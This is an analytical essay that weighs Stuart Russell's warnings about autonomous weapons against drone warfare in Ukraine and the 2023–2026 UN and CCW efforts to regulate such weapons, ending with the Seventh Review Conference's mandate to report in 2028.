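Russell believed that autonomous weapons had already hunted people in Libya. In his memoir he cited a 2021 UN report on the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone about the size of a dinner plate, and wrote that in 2020 such drones had "autonomously" pursued retreating fighters. "Autonomously" is Russell's word, and the phrase he quotes from the report, "hunted down and remotely engaged", would describe a piloted attack equally well. Later that spring he wrote more carefully that the maker claims an "autonomous hit" capability and that the UN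 had reported the drone's use in Libya. That is good evidence that a drone advertised as autonomous took part in the fighting, but it doesn't establish that anyone let it choose its targets.

Others evidently do not count Libya as the first case. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported a test in Ukraine two years earlier, in which drones were instructed to destroy anything in a given area. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), the one-off test involved ten drones and killed two Russian soldiers.

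The account comes from one senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated it as unconfirmed in August. If it is true, it fits Russell's definition of an autonomous weapon exactly and supports his view that such a weapon does not need good judgment, since these drones had orders to attack everything. But people could have flown ten drones themselves, so the test provides little evidence about scale.

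### "In the millions"

Armies now use small drones in the numbers Russell foresaw. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in the past year and needed many more, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that by October the ministry had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. Although the headline refers to production, these figures measure orders and deliveries.

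*Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), published by ArmyInform, the news agency of Ukraine's defence ministry, reports that drones caused 302,000 Russian casualties between January and 25 October, or about a thousand a day. The ministry says it has video of every strike, but the figure is still Ukraine's own count of Russian losses.

Estimates of the drones' share depend on what is being counted. In June, RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (2026) attributed more than 90% of Russian losses to drones. In September, Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026) reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95%. Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, attributes 80% of all casualties in the war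 to drones.

None of these figures separates autonomous weapons from piloted ones, and no public count shows how many drones choose their own targets. The share is probably very small. Choussat writes that people fly most of the small drones directly and leave at most the last stretch of the flight to software. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, judged in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but thought hundreds or thousands of them plausible within a few years.

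So Russell has been right about small weapons in the millions, but not yet about autonomous ones. Scharre's first objection has also been only partly right. Governments did mass-produce small lethal drones, but as battlefield weapons that people aim at particular targets. Using more of these drones therefore still takes more people, and Ukraine is short of them. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, reports that Ukraine's front-line units have only 50 to 60% of their authorised strength. Fedorov wanted to move drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them work from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy. The shortage gives Ukraine's army a strong reason to want what Russell warned about, weapons that can be used in larger numbers without more people.

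### Limits of physics or of AI

Jamming is the other reason for autonomy. A piloted drone usually depends on a radio link, and for most of the war jamming that link has been the most important defence. Software on the drone can take over when the link fails. ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026) reported in August that the Ukrainian ministry wants every front-line drone to have machine vision and AI, and that its online marketplace already offers the army 46 such products. Fibre-optic cable also avoids jamming, because it connects the pilot to the drone without a radio signal. An army that uses cable can put off autonomy for a while, but each drone still needs a pilot, so the number of pilots limits how many drones it can fly.

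Russell had expected the lasting limits on autonomous weapons to come from physics rather than AI. Choussat nearly agrees. He argues that almost all the technology for small, fully autonomous weapons already exists and only needs to be combined, and that the main limit on very small drones is energy. But he concedes that, so far, only people can tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy on a battlefield, see through decoys, or find the weak point of an armoured vehicle. Alvaro (2026) reports in *‘Evolution, not revolution’* that a study by Oleksandra Molloy of the University of New South Wales similarly found human judgment and technical skill still central to success with drones.

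Russell's prediction has not come true so far for war between armies. He wrote in 2015 that engineers had only to combine existing parts, and Choussat says much the same eleven years later. If only that step remained in 2015, either it is harder than both of them suggest or few governments have wanted such weapons.

Choussat favours the second explanation. His concession applies to soldiers, but he argues that an attacker willing to kill civilians indiscriminately does not need a machine with good judgment. Commenters debated his article on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*. One objected that the hard part is making a weapon attack only what its owner wants, and that armies nearly always have civilians nearby whom they want to protect. Someone replied that this was why capable countries had not mass-produced such drones, but that it would not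 restrain anyone who wanted to threaten civilians.

That exchange makes the scenario less likely, though still possible, and also changes it. Russell's weapon is frightening partly because it selects its victims. Choussat's is feasible sooner because it is indiscriminate, so evidence that it is nearly ready does not show that a weapon able to pick out an ethnic group is nearly ready too.

### "Utterly defenceless"

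Soldiers are clearly not defenceless against drones. Choussat reports that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets, and Vivdych (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August 2026. Cost does not always favour the attacker either. Powers cites a Ukrainian foundation that supplies interceptor drones for less than $2,000 each and says they succeed against Russia's long-range attack drones. Scharre told Breaking Defense that a growing threat would give people more reason to invest in countermeasures, and this has happened in Ukraine.

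These successes would not all carry over to autonomous weapons. Some drones miss because of jamming, which does not work on a machine that needs no signal. If three out of four drones fail, an attacker has to send four for each one that gets through. With piloted drones, that takes four times as many flights by trained people, but with autonomous ones it mainly takes more money. Even today's piloted drones cause about a thousand casualties a day, if the Ukrainian count is right, in an army that expects attack every day and has defences against it.

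Civilians in an unprepared city would be much worse off. Choussat argues that nets, interceptors and electronic weapons can protect particular places but not a whole residential area, and that they help only if they are installed beforehand. Weaver made nearly the same complaint in 2017. Russell's phrase "utterly defenceless" is still an exaggeration, since a government can prepare its cities if it spends the money. But Ukraine built up its defences while under attack, and a city that waited until it was attacked would have them too late for the first attack.

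## What scientists, companies and governments have done since

Russell had hoped that AI and robotics researchers would take a position as a profession and that states would agree on a treaty. By December 2026, thousands of researchers had taken a position as individuals, and states had agreed to spend two more years working on an instrument that may not be binding.

### Pledges and professional societies

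In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2015 open letter had placed no such limits on its signatories. About 2,400 people and 160 companies and other organisations, including Google DeepMind, signed the pledge at the start. Nobody enforces it, and it does not cover software that finds targets for a person to approve.

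Russell also wanted the professional societies to act. In his 2022 memoir he repeated, almost word for word, his line from Nature that doing nothing is a vote for continued development. At the time, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, with some 400,000 members, was preparing a policy position. Russell was also starting to put together a task force for the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists. These plans included most of what he had asked for in 2015, but not a vote of the members, which would have been the clearest evidence of what the profession thinks.

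Seven years after the comment, the two societies were still preparing. When Russell testified to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023, he still cited open letters to support his claim to speak for many of the field's leaders.

Survey evidence suggests that Russell was right about the direction of opinion. In 2021, Baobao Zhang and colleagues reported a survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed their colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military work, particularly logistics. Russell made the same distinction when he told the Lords that software people in California were reluctant to work on algorithms that can decide to kill, but not to work on defence in general. He thought this reluctance was the biggest practical problem for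 a government that wanted the weapons, because the most talented researchers would not build them.

His own account of the technology suggests that the problem is smaller than that. He told the same committee that software for such a weapon is much easier to write than software for a self-driving car, since the weapon needs to work only about nine times in ten, and that usable code had been public for years. A government can build that kind of weapon without the best researchers, but it needs them for one that can tell a fighter from a civilian, or that an enemy cannot fool with a pattern painted on a lamp post. A boycott by the best researchers may therefore delay these more advanced weapons more than the cruder ones.

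Some machine-learning researchers have since argued that autonomous weapons endanger their own field. The open letter had predicted a public backlash against AI, but Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, worry more about governments. They argue that if AI determines who wins wars, states will treat expertise, data and chips as strategic resources, and will censor papers, restrict work with foreigners and monitor researchers. They see an early sign of this in China, which has already drawn major universities into AI weapons programmes.

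Simmons-Edler and colleagues also argue that the weapons will make wars more frequent, because much of the opposition at home to a war of aggression comes from the deaths of the country's own soldiers. For the sake of argument, they assume that the weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. This makes their argument more durable than the legal one in Russell's comment, which weakens as AI improves. Better machines can replace more soldiers, which strengthens their argument. But it is still a forecast about politics, and it does not lead them to Russell's remedy. They would prefer to have no such weapons, but in 2024 they thought it was increasingly too late for a full ban. They proposed that armies keep a significant human presence on the battlefield, that governments disclose how autonomous their weapons are, and that universities and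 companies state publicly which military work they accept.

### What companies allow

In 2016 Roger Carr, chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, called it "fundamentally wrong" to leave the decision to kill to machines. According to Russell, he pledged that his company would never allow it. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after employees protested against its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company dropped that commitment in February 2025.

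Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept its restriction, and early in 2026 it refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected on narrower grounds than Russell does. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but accepted that the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. A restriction justified this way can lapse once the models are reliable enough. It also has little to do with Russell's scenario, which does not depend on reliable weapons.

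### Vetoes and definitions

The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision by objecting. Consensus is needed even on the rules and agenda for a formal meeting and the mandate for a group of experts, whose members must then agree on their recommendations. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia held up that November's annual meeting by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other states restricted the participation of observers. Delegates had to meet informally instead.

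Other states besides Russia have used the rule. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the Sixth Review Conference ended in December 2021 without progress towards binding measures because Japan, the United States and others blocked it. Japan did so even though it had said in 2015 that it would not build autonomous weapons.

Russell told the House of Lords that British policy, read literally, was "military suicide", because Britain was giving up autonomous weapons while insisting that its enemies be allowed to have them. He could make sense of the policy only because Britain used the word "autonomous" for machines that can grasp a commander's higher-level intent, and called a weapon that follows identifiable rules "automated". The American and UN definitions, like Russell's own, count these rule-following weapons as autonomous, however simple their software. Russell concluded that, under the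 British definition, the government had renounced only weapons that might never exist.

Such a definition also makes a ban hard to draft. Negotiators can start from a broad definition and prohibit only the weapons that meet further conditions, but they cannot narrow a definition that no weapon meets. When AI researchers asked for a ban in 2016, Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, replied that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define".

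A more charitable explanation is that a government can give up a weapon and still doubt that a treaty would restrain anyone else. The open letter had proposed no way to catch cheats, but Russell offered one in 2023. He conceded that nobody can contain the software, so he proposed that a ban apply to the physical weapons, and above all to their mass production, which is hard to hide. A factory could still make piloted drones that a later software update turns into autonomous ones. To prevent this, a treaty could require that nothing connect a piloted drone's computer to the circuit that fires its weapon. It could also require enough piloting stations for the number of drones.

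It would be harder to win support for these rules now than in 2023, because not letting software decide when to fire would prevent Ukraine's drones from finishing an attack by themselves when the radio link fails.

The war has also damaged the compromise that Russell helped to work out in Boston in 2019, which would ban only small anti-personnel weapons. It was modelled on the St Petersburg Declaration, which came about after Russia invented a musket ball that exploded inside the body. Russian diplomats saw that the invention could start an arms race and called the meeting, and Russell thinks the resulting ban still roughly holds. A similar limit could rule out swarms as weapons of mass destruction, but he expected a black market in weapons of the banned sizes. He also thought that bans on chemical and biological weapons work partly because they are morally simple. The chemical ban even forbids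 the use in war of irritants that many countries let their police use.

In 2019 few armies had the autonomous weapons that the compromise would have required them to give up, but now it would deprive an army short of soldiers, like Ukraine's, of the ones it most wants.

### Votes without a veto

In 2022 Russell predicted that diplomacy would move to the UN General Assembly, which does not need unanimity. The following year the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). Austria introduced it with 43 other states (*Large majority against killer robots*, 2023), and Germany and the United States voted for it. China, Israel and Iran abstained.

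The committee has voted every year since. Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, reported the 2024 result in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and the 2025 result in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
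| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

The full Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution that December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported the committee's latest resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Support for a treaty is weaker than these majorities suggest. The United States voted yes in 2023 though it did not want binding rules, and a yes vote commits a government to little. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York that were open to every UN member for the first time. But in 2025 the states voting yes called on the CCW to complete its work with a view to future negotiations, which returned the matter to the CCW, where Russia and the United States have a veto.

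The number of states that want binding rules is the better measure. Stop Killer Robots reported 98 halfway through the November 2026 conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In 2022, Russell had counted 30 in favour of a treaty to ban the weapons. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a binding instrument could regulate most autonomous weapons and ban only some, but support has clearly grown.

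### The Seventh Review Conference

States came to Geneva on 16 November 2026 better prepared than they had been in 2021. In 2023 they had told a group of governmental experts to work out, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair drafted what is known as the rolling text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from that draft. A year later more than 70 countries were ready, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to an AFP report in Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The agreement removed some of the difficulty over definitions that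 Fallon had cited.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed to start negotiating a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, set out their plan in October. The conference settled for much less:

| | What the seven states proposed | What the conference agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate | "Elaborate" |
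| Result | A draft protocol to the CCW | An international instrument, binding or not |
| Timetable | 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft that year | Two years of work, with a report in 2028 |

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Drawing on Politico's reporting, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates negotiated informally. The United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines. Its Defense Department had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. Washington has long preferred voluntary rules. Russell criticized its earlier attempt, a political declaration of February 2023, telling the Lords that nearly all the declaration's requirements would "apply equally well to the manufacture and sale of sandwiches".

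European governments were divided. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were among the states resisting binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol, and the final wording is close to the German position. Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland, all sponsors of the October plan, made concessions in the last hours because, a Brazilian diplomat said, they feared leaving with nothing.

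Delegates reached the agreement after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. They settled on the word "elaborate" because some countries had refused "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, explained in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expects the work to identify which weapons the law of war already forbids and which ones states could regulate instead.

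Russell told the CCW in 2015 that compliance with that law was the wrong question, and his objection applies to this way of dividing the weapons. A small drone that reliably distinguishes soldiers from civilians might pass every legal test and fall into the group that states only regulate. A million of them would still be the weapon of mass destruction he warns about. Unless the experts add limits on numbers or size, they could succeed on Thoeni's terms without preventing the scenario Russell describes.

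In Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), Thoeni called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, had published in August the elements it wanted in a binding treaty (ICRC, 2026) and had called for states to draft one within a year. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also pressed for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message to the delegates, according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

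NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a treaty. Its legal adviser, Georgia Hinds, said leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm would cross a moral line, however much the technology improved. Stop Killer Robots complained to AFP of a "watered-down mandate", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the technology was "racing ahead".

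The campaigners are right that delay favours the technology, but the phrase "dead end" in Deen's headline goes too far, because the mandate still allows a binding treaty. Meanwhile, commanders remain answerable under the existing law of war, so NPR's description of the weapons as "unregulated" is also too strong. A treaty would do little about most of the harm that drones do today, because people still control them. NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year.

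A binding treaty in 2028 would need the consent of both Russia and the United States, and neither wants one. For that reason some observers and former officers told Reuters that states should be ready to negotiate outside the CCW. Russell had named two precedents for doing so in 2022. The General Assembly adopted the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 after a consensus body had failed to, and six non-governmental organisations started the movement that led to the landmine treaty. But the test-ban treaty has never entered into force, because several states that must ratify it have not, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three countries could still stigmatise the weapons and shrink the open market for them, as Walsh had hoped in 2015, but it would not bind the governments best able to build them by the million.
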